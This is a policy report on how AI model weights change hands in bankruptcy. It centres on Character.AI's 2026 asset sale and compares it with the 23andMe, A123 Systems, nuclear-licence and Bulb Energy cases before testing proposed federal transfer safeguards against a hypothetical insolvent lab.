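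The winning cash price of $24.7 million was almost two and a half times the opening bid, so the auction worked well for creditors. It was less than 1% of the $2.7 billion that Google reportedly paid in 2024 for its licence and the staff it hired. The price covers the app, the brand and the user accounts as well as the weights, and the published figures do not include a separate price for the weights.

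A buyer willing to spend $25 million could therefore get every model that a once-prominent AI company owned. A more capable model would presumably cost more, but this price would not have deterred a government or a wealthy criminal group. In its announcement, the company did not compare the security of the two highest bidders or say whether it had considered security.

### Where the models, code and data go

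The table shows how the two deals divide the assets if the judge approves them.

| Asset | Disney | Smirks and Pangs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models and their weights | No | Yes |
| Code for training, running and safety | Non-exclusive licence | Probably ownership, subject to Disney's licence |
| Nine patents | Non-exclusive licence | Ownership, subject to Disney's licence |
| App, website and brand | No | Yes |
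| Adult users' accounts and chats | No | Yes |
| Under-18 users' accounts and data | No | No |

The entry on code is partly an inference. Disney takes only a licence, and Smirks and Pangs bid for everything outside that licence, so Smirks and Pangs should end up owning the code.

The sale separates the weights from most of the people who know how they work. Disney employs the former staff and can use their code, but it doesn't get the models. Those go to Smirks and Pangs, whose contract, according to the attorneys general, required it to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer. It may recruit others, and it will need to if it wants to keep the safety filters working.

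The News International reports that the sale includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure. If the models stay on the same rented machines, the handover may mainly involve changing the passwords and the account name. This would reduce the risk of losing a copy in transit, but the buyer would still have to make sure that former employees can no longer log in.

Smirks and Pangs will not necessarily be the only holder of Character.AI's model weights. Google's 2024 licence covered the language-model technology Character.AI had at the time, so Google may have copies of older models.

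### What the attorneys general objected to

The states objected to the bidding rules, Disney's licence and the sale to Smirks and Pangs. By late November their coalition had 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. Their main concern was the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) lists five objections to the sale:

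- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour users' requests to delete their data.
- The buyer could pass the data to a related company or a new owner without telling anyone.
- Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and legal risks that it had not disclosed to the court, the states or users.
- The chatbot service itself appeared to break state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices.
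- The only known bidder was anonymous.

The second objection would be just as serious for weights, because a court that carefully checked Smirks and Pangs would have checked only the first new owner. A resale would normally happen outside bankruptcy, with no judge to approve it. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), Oregon's attorney general likewise objected that nothing would stop the buyer from reselling the information.

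The sale contract supports the first objection. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the template that the company gave bidders. The template also offered the assets "as is" and said that investigations by states would not count as a serious problem with them.

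In the version that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, Character.AI made privacy promises about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators. But *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that these promises would lapse when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety for the period after that. The contract also required a court order that would let the chats move without further consent, protect the buyer from claims over earlier conversations, and impose no duties the buyer had not accepted.

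That last requirement matters for any attempt to attach safety conditions to a sale of weights. A judge can refuse to approve an order in the form the buyer wants, but the buyer may then be free to walk away. Judge Shannon has a backup bidder, so the threat of losing the buyer is weaker than it would be if there were only one.

### The company's replies and the under-18 accounts

Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data as part of a sale. After the auction, it denied selling the data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs, the buyer, would continue to run the service, and that users' information had to move with the service so that users could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said the buyer was committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards.

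The first point is reasonable, because many adult users probably want to keep their conversations and deleting everything would destroy much of the service's value to a buyer. The buyer's commitment is harder to assess, because a company announcement is weaker than a promise in the contract or a court order. The November contract contained no such promise, although the parties could have changed it during the auction.

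The company's most important concession was to exclude all accounts of users under 18, and their data, from the sale. The attorneys general had asked for at least this. The cash price more than doubled from the opening bid to the end of the auction, so the exclusion does not seem to have driven bidders away, though they might have offered more without it.

The exclusion can protect only minors the company has identified. In 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Teenagers who wanted to continue had a reason to register as adults. The buyer would receive their accounts with the rest unless an age check identified them as minors.

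### The privacy ombudsman

The ombudsman rule depends on the seller's privacy policy, so the parties argued about what Character.AI had promised. The company stated in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but the policy also seemed to allow some transfers. The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous" and on 27 October asked for an ombudsman.

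Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that a Character.AI chatbot told a user who asked about privacy that it would share nothing without explicit permission. The rule on ombudsmen applies to a policy that a company discloses to people while offering them a product. The states could argue that a chatbot's answer to a customer is such a disclosure, but the company would reply that invented characters don't set its policies.

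*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), citing MLex, reports that at a hearing on 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The U.S. Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, 13 days before the auction and 19 days before the sale hearing.

Thomson's role as ombudsman covers more than chat logs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that the ombudsman must review any sale involving user accounts, chats, sensitive personal information, "or AI-related assets and platform operations". This appears to include the models, so Thomson could advise the judge on whether the weights contain users' private information.

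### The request to exclude models

In their November filing, the attorneys general asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), an opinion article that supports the request, explains the reasoning. Character.AI has acknowledged that it trains models on users' conversations and that the data it processes may contain personal information. Since models can memorise such information, deleting a child's chats from a database does not necessarily remove them from the weights.

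Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that Character.AI collected personal disclosures from children under 13 without verified parental consent and used them to improve its model. If that is true, part of the model's value comes from information the company had no right to use, and its creditors would benefit from that information if the model were sold.

The states cited two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained a model deletion order, which requires a company to destroy a model built with unlawfully obtained data. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to destroy models and algorithms built with biometric information collected through the app. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built with personal information from children under 13 who had used Kurbo's programme. The Consumer Federation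 of America also raised model deletion in a letter to the judge (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*).

These cases show that American regulators can treat a trained model as the product of a privacy violation. The facts of the Kurbo case are similar, since it also involved children's data. Both cases are weaker as precedents for a bankruptcy judge. The companies agreed to the orders in settlements, so no court had to rule on a serious challenge to them. The FTC was also acting against the companies that had collected the data, before they had sold the models to anyone else. The allegations against Character.AI are still largely unproven, and its creditors would bear the cost of destroying its property.

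A judge who accepted the argument would need to know which models to exclude. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If the records are good enough, the ombudsman could use them to identify the models trained on children's chats. If most of the models were trained on those chats, the buyer might get the app without any models to run it.

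The files of a model excluded from the sale would remain in the estate, and the remaining staff would have to guard them until someone decided what to do with them. They could later be sold to another buyer or left on a forgotten server. An exclusion order would therefore protect people better if it also set a date for deleting the files and required proof that the company had erased its backups.

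The announced terms do not seem to meet the states' request. They exclude the accounts and data of under-18 users, but the list of assets going to Smirks and Pangs includes the AI models, with no stated exceptions. The judge could add an exception at the hearing.

If a regulator later sought an order requiring Smirks and Pangs to delete the model, the company would probably argue that buying it free and clear of old claims protects it from a remedy for Character.AI's conduct. The regulator could answer that running a model that reveals children's secrets is a new violation by the company itself. No court appears to have decided whether that argument would support destroying the model.

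Model deletion was the remedy in this case that came closest to controlling the weights. But whether a model qualifies for deletion depends on how the company obtained its training data, not on what the model can do. A harmless chatbot trained on unlawfully collected messages could qualify, while a highly capable hacking model trained on lawful data would not.

### State chatbot laws as conditions of sale

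The attorneys general also argued that the company could not transfer the platform without the safeguards required by state consumer protection laws and by companion-chatbot laws, which regulate services that hold personal or emotional conversations with users. Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private*, which reproduces a statement from Connecticut's attorney general, lists California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut as states whose chatbot safety laws take effect on 1 January 2027. If the sale closes on schedule, that will be about a day after the buyer takes ownership.

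The chatbot laws are likely to be more useful here than the frontier AI laws, because they apply to whoever runs the service. Smirks and Pangs would have to comply even though it didn't train the models, and it couldn't avoid the laws by buying assets instead of shares.

It is less clear that the laws allow a judge to block the transfer itself, because a law about how to run a chatbot does not necessarily restrict who may buy one. The company could reply that the states should enforce such a law only after the buyer starts operating the service. The states would prefer conditions in the sale order, because they could then check the buyer's plans before it took over and ask the bankruptcy court to enforce the conditions. Their best route to such conditions is the ombudsman rule, which makes the judge consider whether the sale would violate other law.

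This approach would work only for buyers that offer a service to the public. If Smirks and Pangs closed the app and kept the weights for its own research, chatbot laws would have little to regulate, and the frontier laws would not cover what the chatbot laws left unregulated.

### The question of dangerous capabilities

Nobody appears to have objected that the models were too capable to sell, or that the buyer might fail to protect them from theft. Neither concern is among the five that the Illinois attorney general lists. The U.S. Trustee and the Consumer Federation of America concentrated on privacy. The closest objection was that a bidder was anonymous and might have foreign investors, which the states raised mainly to show that nobody could hold the buyer responsible for users' data. The full court filings may mention security in passing, but it was not a prominent issue.

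The objectors were probably right to focus on the chats, because Character.AI had largely turned from training its own models to adapting open-weight ones. Anyone who wanted the underlying abilities could download the original models for free, without bidding. The adapted versions added skill at playing characters and possibly traces of private conversations, and privacy law was the natural way to address both.

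The case is good evidence of how a court handles models as assets. The company listed the weights alongside its brand and patents, invited bids, and chose the highest cash offer. No one had to show that the buyer could keep the weights secure. The weights are scheduled to change owners 80 days after the bankruptcy filing.

Neither the Commerce Department nor the judge had reason to act in the Character.AI case, but the sale of a dangerous model might be handled differently. The department might step in if the buyer were foreign, and a judge with evidence of a serious threat to the public would probably look harder for a legal reason to delay the sale.

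A sale that was more dangerous in other ways could attract less scrutiny. The attorneys general intervened because millions of people, including children, had confided in the company's chatbots. State consumer protection law gave them clear grounds to appear, and the Bankruptcy Code provided an ombudsman. A lab that sold a hacking model to a few business customers might have no children's data and no privacy promise to break. Its creditors would have lawyers at the hearing, but the people at risk from the model might have nobody to represent them.

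## How other industries transfer dangerous or sensitive assets

Character.AI put its weights up for auction without anyone having to check whether the buyer could guard them. Some other industries have rules for checking a new owner, or for keeping a failed company under control until a new owner is found. Four useful comparisons are a genetic testing company, a battery maker with military contracts, nuclear power stations and a British energy supplier. They show that such rules can work in their own industries, but they don't show that the rules would work for model weights, because a seller can hand over weights and still keep a copy.

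### 23andMe's genetic data

23andMe tested customers' saliva to report on their ancestry and health. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in March 2025 and put nearly all its assets up for sale, including the test results. According to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025), the company had more than 15 million customers, and about 80% of them had agreed to let researchers use their data. Of the four comparisons, this is the closest to a sale of weights, because genetic data also consists of files that anyone with access can copy.

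23andMe first said that it would not seek a privacy ombudsman. White and Williams' *Data for sale* explains that the legal basis for this position was the company's view that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. Character.AI later made the same argument about its own policy. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, reports that more than 25 state attorneys general and the U.S. Trustee asked for an ombudsman, partly because 23andMe had amended its policy many times and nobody had settled which version covered which customers' data. The company offered to appoint its own data representative instead, but agreed to an ombudsman at a hearing on 29 April.

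According to Guerrini and McGuire (2025), the agreement required the ombudsman to report on the buyer's security programme as well as on privacy law and the costs and benefits for customers. The section of the Code on an ombudsman's job does not mention security, so the parties went further than the law required. Guerrini and McGuire also wanted the ombudsman to look at one question about the buyer's intended use of the files, namely its position on investigative genetic genealogy, in which police compare DNA to find relatives of an unknown person.

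The ombudsman, Neil Richards, filed his report on 11 June. He could not "conclude with certainty" that the sale fitted 23andMe's privacy policy, Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025) reports. He recommended that the company get separate consent from customers before selling their data to either of the two remaining bidders.

One of those bidders was the drug company Regeneron, which had agreed in May to pay $256 million. The other was the TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, had set up that month to buy the company. TTAM won with $305 million, and Regeneron became the backup bidder. *23andMe wins Eighth Circuit decision allowing sale to move forward*, by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented 23andMe, says TTAM promised to follow the existing privacy policies and made binding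 commitments to add more protections. Customers would still be able to delete their data at any time. According to MarketBeat, TTAM also pledged two years of a free protection service.

California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still objected, arguing that their genetic privacy laws required 23andMe to get opt-in consent from every customer, according to MedTech Dive. Judge Brian Walsh held a two-day hearing and approved the sale on 27 June, writing that the deal "involves a sale of customer data only in a technical sense". That makes some sense for this buyer, since the founder would run the same service under the same policies. A federal appeals court later let the sale go ahead.

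The judge therefore approved the sale without the individual consent that the ombudsman had recommended. The ombudsman's report may still have put pressure on the bidders to offer better terms. TTAM accepted new limits on how it could use the data and still paid 19% more than Regeneron's original offer. But a founder who wants her company back may pay more than other bidders would, so the price does not show that such limits cost the seller nothing.

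A court could likewise ask an expert to examine a buyer's security before a sale of weights. Richards reported about six weeks after the parties agreed to an ombudsman, which is fast enough for a sale of this kind. Character.AI's ombudsman had less than half that time before the sale hearing.

Other parts of the case do not carry over. The customers had a claim to be heard because the files were about them, and they could delete their records before the sale. People whom a hacking model might harm have no record in it to delete. The judge also relied on the management staying the same, so that reasoning would offer little comfort if the buyer were a new shell company. Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025) observe in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* that customers may be relieved that the founder got their data, but that existing laws do not fully protect genetic data from misuse.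 They also point out that companies have sold genetic data before. Conditions on the latest buyer do not cover copies that earlier buyers received.

### A123 Systems and its military contracts

A123 Systems, which made lithium-ion batteries for electric cars, power grids and the American military, filed for bankruptcy in October 2012. The Department of Energy had awarded it $249 million in grants, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A123 purchase by Chinese firm approved by US*, so selling its technology to a foreign company was bound to be controversial.

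The American car-parts maker Johnson Controls first offered $125 million for A123's car battery business. At the auction in December, it bid jointly with the Japanese company NEC and lost to Wanxiang, a Chinese car-parts group. The winning bid was $256.6 million, according to Skadden (2013), the law firm that represented A123 before CFIUS. Navitas Systems, an American company, bought A123's government business separately for $2.25 million. That business accounted for less than 1% of the combined price, so creditors lost little, if anything, from the split.

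Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS clearance of controversial transaction demonstrates focus on national security not politics* concludes that the split was most likely meant to make CFIUS approval easier. It is unclear whether the parties thought of it themselves or acted on a hint from officials.

A judge approved the sale in December, but Wanxiang could not close until CFIUS finished its review. According to an account relayed by the American Bankruptcy Institute, A123's lawyer said at the hearing that CFIUS would need a 45-day extension after its first 30-day review. Johnson Controls told reporters that it would still buy the car battery business if the government blocked Wanxiang, according to S&P Global. The company also reportedly hired lobbyists to stir up opposition. The estate therefore had a likely second buyer, but that buyer had an interest in making the first sale fail.

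CFIUS cleared Wanxiang's purchase of A123 in late January 2013, more than a month after the judge approved it. The Treasury would not confirm the decision (Chase, 2013, *Wanxiang says panel approves A123 sale*), so the public learned of it from Wanxiang.

The sale of A123 Systems separated its military and commercial businesses less cleanly than the list of assets suggests. Just Auto's *US Wanxiang secures CFIUS approval for A123 Systems buy* lists what Wanxiang received: the car, grid and commercial businesses, their technology and customer contracts, plants in three American states, and operations in China. The excluded business was in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and included the contracts with the US military. But Foley & Lardner's *A123's Latest Twist Into Business History* quotes a report that Wanxiang would get "all of A123's technology". If so, the split kept Wanxiang away from the military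 customers and their projects more than from the knowledge behind the batteries. Critics quoted in IBTimes UK's *China's Wanxiang Gets Nod to Acquire US Battery Maker A123 Systems* doubted that anyone could separate the military and commercial sides of the company.

A failed AI developer could take the same basic approach, selling its app, brand and customer contracts to the highest bidder and its most capable model to a buyer that the government has checked. The precedent shows that one auction can handle separate buyers, and that a seller will sometimes give up part of the business to win a regulator's approval for the rest. Character.AI has already divided its assets between two buyers, though for commercial reasons.

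A company can separate one model file from another, but it can't easily remove one ability from a model and leave the others, because the same weights that help a model write software also help it attack software. If a lab sold its defence contracts to an American company and its main model to a foreign one, it would repeat the weakness in the A123 deal. The sale would keep the military contracts away from the foreign buyer but still give that buyer the technology.

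Selling the whole model separately avoids that problem, but the app's buyer would then need an alternative, such as an open-weight model or access to the old model through an interface that the vetted buyer controls. Either is possible but would probably lower the app's price. A forgotten snapshot on the app's servers could also give the app's buyer a copy of the model.

### Nuclear licences

American law is much stricter about nuclear power. Under section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may transfer a nuclear licence without written consent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule covers transfers made "either voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly", including through a change in who controls the licence holder, so it applies to share purchases, foreclosures and bankruptcy sales.

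The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must decide whether a new holder is fit to have a reactor licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of licenses* requires the applicant to explain why it wants the transfer and to provide the same information about its identity, technical skills and finances as it would for a first licence. The NRC can request a certified court order proving the applicant's right to the site, but that right remains subject to the licensing rules. A bankruptcy judge can therefore decide who owns a reactor, but cannot authorise the new owner to run it.

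Lenders can still take reactors as collateral. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Creditor regulations* (2012) gives general consent to mortgages and other liens, so a lender does not need permission for each loan. It needs the NRC's consent only if it wants to take over the licence. This division is sensible because who runs the plant matters much more to the public than who is owed money.

The system also requires American reactor owners to set aside money for decommissioning, the cleanup and dismantling of a closed plant, long before they need it. They commonly keep the money in a trust that they cannot spend on ordinary business. If an owner goes bankrupt, the trust should still be there, and the owner's creditors should not be able to take it.

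FirstEnergy Solutions, an electricity company, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 31 March 2018. Its subsidiaries owned and ran four reactors at three plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio. One subsidiary notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of the bankruptcy in a letter dated 2 April. *In the Matter of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company* (2019), the NRC order that approved the transfer, describes what followed.

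The company planned to emerge from bankruptcy under a new parent, with some of its creditors and the new managers holding the shares at first. It applied for the NRC's consent in April 2019 and sent further information six times. The bankruptcy court confirmed the plan on 16 October, but the new owners could not take over the reactors until the NRC agreed. The NRC gave its consent on 2 December, just over seven months after the application.

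The NRC found the new companies qualified and attached conditions to its approval. The companies had to prove they had the required insurance, and the applicants had to set up a trust to cover a shortfall in the decommissioning money for one of the Pennsylvania reactors. The approval would lapse if the deal did not close within a year. An environmental group's request for a hearing was still pending, so the NRC kept the power to change or withdraw its approval later.

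FirstEnergy's license transfer application did not name the new companies, which seems similar to the Character.AI sale, where the bidder was anonymous. The NRC could still assess the proposed structure and its ability to run the plants. The companies had names, all beginning with "Energy Harbor", by the time the NRC issued its press release, *NRC Approves License Transfers for FirstEnergy Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

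Each later buyer also needs consent. When the new owner sold the same four reactors to Vistra, another power company, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to approve the transfer, which it did in September 2023 (*NRC Approves License Transfers for Energy Harbor Nuclear Plants*, 2023). This requirement rules out the kind of quiet resale that the attorneys general feared in the Character.AI case. The NRC has also handled a steady number of deals, reviewing more than 115 transfer applications since 1999.

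The financial rules may soon change. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed more flexible decommissioning funding for advanced reactors. In September it proposed changes to the financial tests for applicants and to the rules on using decommissioning trusts (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Neither proposal would remove the need for consent to a transfer.

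Requiring a regulator's consent to transfers works for reactors partly because there are few of them and they cannot move. An owner could not quickly deliver one to an unapproved buyer, keep a duplicate, or hide it from inspectors. The operating licence is also valuable, so owners have good reason to cooperate. Nobody yet needs a licence to hold model weights, so regulators have no licence transfer to refuse.

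Nuclear material is a closer match to model weights than a reactor is, because a thief can carry it away. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inalienability of licenses* applies the same consent rule to licences to possess material such as enriched uranium, and requires the applicant to show its qualifications and its funding for decommissioning. Inspectors can check for theft by weighing the material and comparing the result with the records, because theft reduces the amount that remains. Copying model weights leaves the original unchanged, so counting the authorised copies would not reveal the theft.

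A seven-month delay also matters less for a plant that can run for decades than for model weights. At the hypothetical auction's $20 million a month, that delay would cost $140 million, and it would use up the entire lead in hacking that AISI found closed models to have.

The case for setting money aside in advance applies better to model weights, although deleting a file costs almost nothing compared with dismantling a reactor. The main expense would be paying trusted people to guard the weights, search for copies and confirm that they had erased them, when the company could no longer pay its staff.

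### Special administration in Britain

In Britain, a failed company that provides an essential service, such as energy or water, can be put into special administration. A court appoints an administrator whose first duty is to keep the service running, whereas an ordinary administrator works for the company's creditors. The government can provide the money. The National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* describes this as one of two ways to protect customers when an energy supplier fails. The other is the supplier of last resort process, in which the regulator, Ofgem, chooses another company to take the customers.

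Bulb Energy was the first supplier to enter the regime. Another supplier would have struggled to absorb its roughly 1.5 million customers at short notice. Wholesale gas prices rose almost sixfold between February and December 2021, while Ofgem's price cap limited what suppliers could charge. Bulb had not bought enough energy in advance at fixed prices. It collapsed in November 2021, and the court appointed administrators from the advisory firm Teneo.

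The administrators kept supplying Bulb's customers while they looked for a buyer. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, heard that officials had hoped to sell the company by the summer of 2022. They identified Octopus Energy as the buyer only in October. Octopus took over the customers, the business assets and certain liabilities, including money owed to customers who had overpaid. The government helped pay for the customers' energy during the handover, on condition that Octopus repaid it.

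City AM's *Cost of bailing out failed firm Bulb Energy balloons to £6.5bn* reports that the government's budget forecaster raised its estimate of the bailout's cost from £2.2 billion in March 2022 to £6.5 billion by that autumn. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) put actual gross funding at £3.02 billion by the end of January 2023. It estimated that about £240 million would remain after Octopus's repayments, and the government planned to recover this from energy customers, not taxpayers.

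Energy prices then fell, and Octopus made its final payment on 30 September 2024, almost three years after the collapse. NotLtd's *Octopus Energy to Repay £3bn Taxpayer Support for Bulb Rescue* gives an expected net cost of about £6.1 million and quotes a senior official's estimate that the government would recover more than 99% of what it was owed. The final figure would be known only when the administration ended, which officials expected in 2025. NotLtd's later article, *UK Government nets £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter*, reports a £1.5 billion profit, but that figure seems to leave out the administration's cost of about £1.5 billion.

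The small final bill is weak evidence that the regime is cheap. City AM's *Octopus to repay £3bn of Bulb nationalisation costs after supplier's collapse* attributes the improvement to falling energy prices, which the administrators did not control. The government took on an open-ended risk when it stepped in, and might have lost billions if prices had stayed high.

This approach is attractive for a failed AI developer because it immediately puts someone in charge who has money and legal authority and does not have to accept the highest offer. An administrator could pay the security staff, change the passwords and take time to choose a buyer, while a Chapter 7 trustee might have no cash for any of this. It might also cost far less than the Bulb rescue, where most of the money went on buying energy for the public, because the government could keep a few terabytes of weights offline without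 paying the developer's whole computing bill.

But continuity of service is the wrong duty for a dangerous model. Bulb's customers needed gas and electricity through the winter, and the public wanted the supply to continue. The safest course for a model that criminals could use for hacking might be to switch it off, but an administrator told to keep the service going might sell it to whichever company could serve its customers soonest. A law for weights would have to state whether safety or continuity comes first when customers depend on a model that is dangerous to others.

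The British regime can also recover a loss by spreading it across the energy bills that almost every household pays. AI has no similar source of repayment. The government could charge AI developers a levy instead, but there are few large ones, and a crisis that ruined one might weaken the rest.

### Who decides and who pays

The table compares the four systems as they worked in these cases.

| Case | Who approves the new owner | Who pays | If no acceptable buyer appears |
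|---|---|---|---|
| 23andMe | Bankruptcy judge, after an ombudsman's report | The estate, and so its creditors | No set plan; the data stays with the estate |
| A123 Systems | Bankruptcy judge, and CFIUS for the foreign buyer | The estate and the buyer | No set plan; a rival was ready to buy part of the business |
| Nuclear licences | The NRC, even if a court has approved the deal | The owner, through insurance and a decommissioning fund | The present owner stays responsible and can close the plant |
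| Special administration (Bulb) | The administrators, with the government's agreement | The government first, then the buyer and energy customers | The administrators keep the service running with public money |

The last column shows how the bankruptcy sales differ from the two regulated industries. 23andMe and A123 each had a second willing buyer, so neither judge had to decide what to do with a sensitive asset that only an unsuitable bidder wanted. The nuclear rules and special administration do not depend on a second bidder appearing, because someone already has a duty to look after the asset and a way to pay for it.

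Refusing a buyer also has a more certain effect in those industries. If the NRC refuses a transfer, the reactor stays in the same place under the same licence. Refusing a buyer for weights would leave the files with a failing developer and anyone else who had a copy, and none of the four systems includes a reliable way to find undisclosed copies.

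## Proposed safeguards tested against the cases

A safeguard for model weights has to work even if several parties already hold copies or the owner has no money left to protect its own. The main federal proposals of 2026 mostly cover how developers train and release new models, but some provisions could also apply when an existing model changes hands.

### Amodei's outline and the bills in Congress

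In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on using new models to build their successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. None is about a change of owner.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes details of Amodei's proposal that could still affect a buyer. Amodei wants companies to assess a new frontier model each time they start training it or using it internally, and the government to be able to block releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. If such a law covered every company that ran a frontier model, the government could stop a buyer from using one. A shell company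 would escape the law if it covered only companies that train models, as the state laws do.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement by the date it transfers ownership of a frontier model. The statement covers the developer's own owners, addresses and contacts, but the bill does not require it to name the buyer. The developer could also submit it on the day of the sale, when the buyer may already have the files. A licence would not trigger a new statement, because the developer keeps ownership.

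The bill's emergency orders could reach some buyers that have trained nothing. An order already served on the lab would also bind its "successors and assigns", which probably includes whoever buys the weights, even though the Commerce Department could not open a new case against a shell company. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model too, so the buyer could not escape it by fine-tuning or compressing the model. Only the federal courts in Washington, D.C., could set the order aside, so a bankruptcy judge in Delaware could not remove it as part of a sale.

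Timing limits this power. Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk while the lab still had the model, which would be hard if the model was unused on a server. To renew a final order, Commerce would need a new finding about a frontier developer's use of the model, and after the sale there may be no frontier developer using it. A buyer might only have to wait out the first two orders, which last about four and a half months at most.

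The bill could also stop states from filling the gap. It would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. In that part of the bill, a developer includes anyone who "owns" a model. A state therefore could not require a shell company to report a theft of its weights, even though the federal bill would not require it either. The sponsors may not have intended this, and they could fix it by giving owners the federal duties as well. States could apparently still set minimum security standards, since the bar does not list security.

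Two other bills before the U.S. Congress deal with related problems. One concerns foreign adversaries' unauthorised acquisition of American models' capabilities, including weights, but a sale the owner agrees to may not count as unauthorised. The other, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require licences to export certain chips. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it is one of three bills Amodei supports.

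### An invented insolvency

No lab is known to have gone bankrupt with a dangerous unreleased model, so this test of the safeguards uses a hypothetical one. Suppose an American lab has trained a model that can break into power companies' networks without human help. The lab has not released it, and no open-weight model will match it for seven months. Then the lab's main investor withdraws. The lab files for Chapter 11 with $30 million in cash, running costs of $20 million a month, and 40 of its 400 employees left. Copies of the weights are on its own servers and at a cloud company.

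An investment fund has lent the lab $1 billion, with the weights as collateral. An established lab offers $600 million in cash for the model. The fund plans to bid that debt instead of cash, through a new American company that has no engineers. Under current law, the fund's bid would probably win without anyone checking whether the new company could protect the weights.

### Government approval before a transfer

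The US government already approves some model releases informally. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration agreed to a broad launch in July 2026. A transfer rule would extend government approval to private sales and licences.

Under an illustrative rule, a company would need the Commerce Department's approval before transferring the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule would cover sales, licences that include a copy of the weights, foreclosures and changes of control. The recipient would have to name its owners and backers, say where it planned to run the model, and pass a security inspection. Anyone who knowingly completed a transfer without approval would commit a crime. The rule would stop applying to a model once an open-weight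 model matched it, much as the 2025 export control on weights would have done.

Someone would have to write the security standard. The think tank ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's safety framework to minimum standards. The government could judge buyers by the same standards, which would be fairer than inventing requirements for each sale.

Release approvals show how such a rule could fail. According to *What Should Be Done*, an essay from the time of the GPT-5.6 restrictions, nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get permission. ARI also criticises the government for blocking releases on unspecified criteria. This uncertainty is worse in a bankruptcy, because the seller may run out of money while it waits. Amodei asks for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland expects disputes anyway,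 because the science of risk assessment is immature, but still prefers government decisions to letting companies judge their own risks.

Review deadlines would also have to fit the auction schedule. In the Character.AI case, the court approved the bidding rules 27 days before the auction, so a 30-day review starting that day would have ended three days too late. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* set the deadline for objections to the sale six days before bids were due. If the winner had been an approved opening bidder, as Disney was, no one could object to its selection after the auction. A transfer rule would work better if every bidder applied on entering the auction and the agency reviewed all the applications at once.

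The agency would also need inspectors and money. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, points out that the FRONTIER Act creates a new office to receive reports but gives it no budget and no power to demand documents. An agency with the same limits could review a buyer's paperwork but could not inspect its servers.

Lenders would object that the rule leaves fewer possible buyers, which lowers sale prices, so they would recover less and charge more for credit. In the hypothetical insolvency, the fund would receive $600 million in cash instead of a model for which it was ready to bid $1 billion. The $400 million difference is a poor measure of its loss, because the fund was bidding debt that the lab could not repay. If the fund could have resold the weights to an unapproved buyer for $700 million, the rule would cost it $100 million. For a lab with a 5%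 chance of failing each year, lenders would want about $5 million a year to cover that loss, or half a percentage point on a $1 billion loan. xAI paid 12.5% on some of its secured debt in 2025, so the extra cost looks bearable. It would be higher for weak labs with little to pledge except their weights, and higher still if the review were slow.

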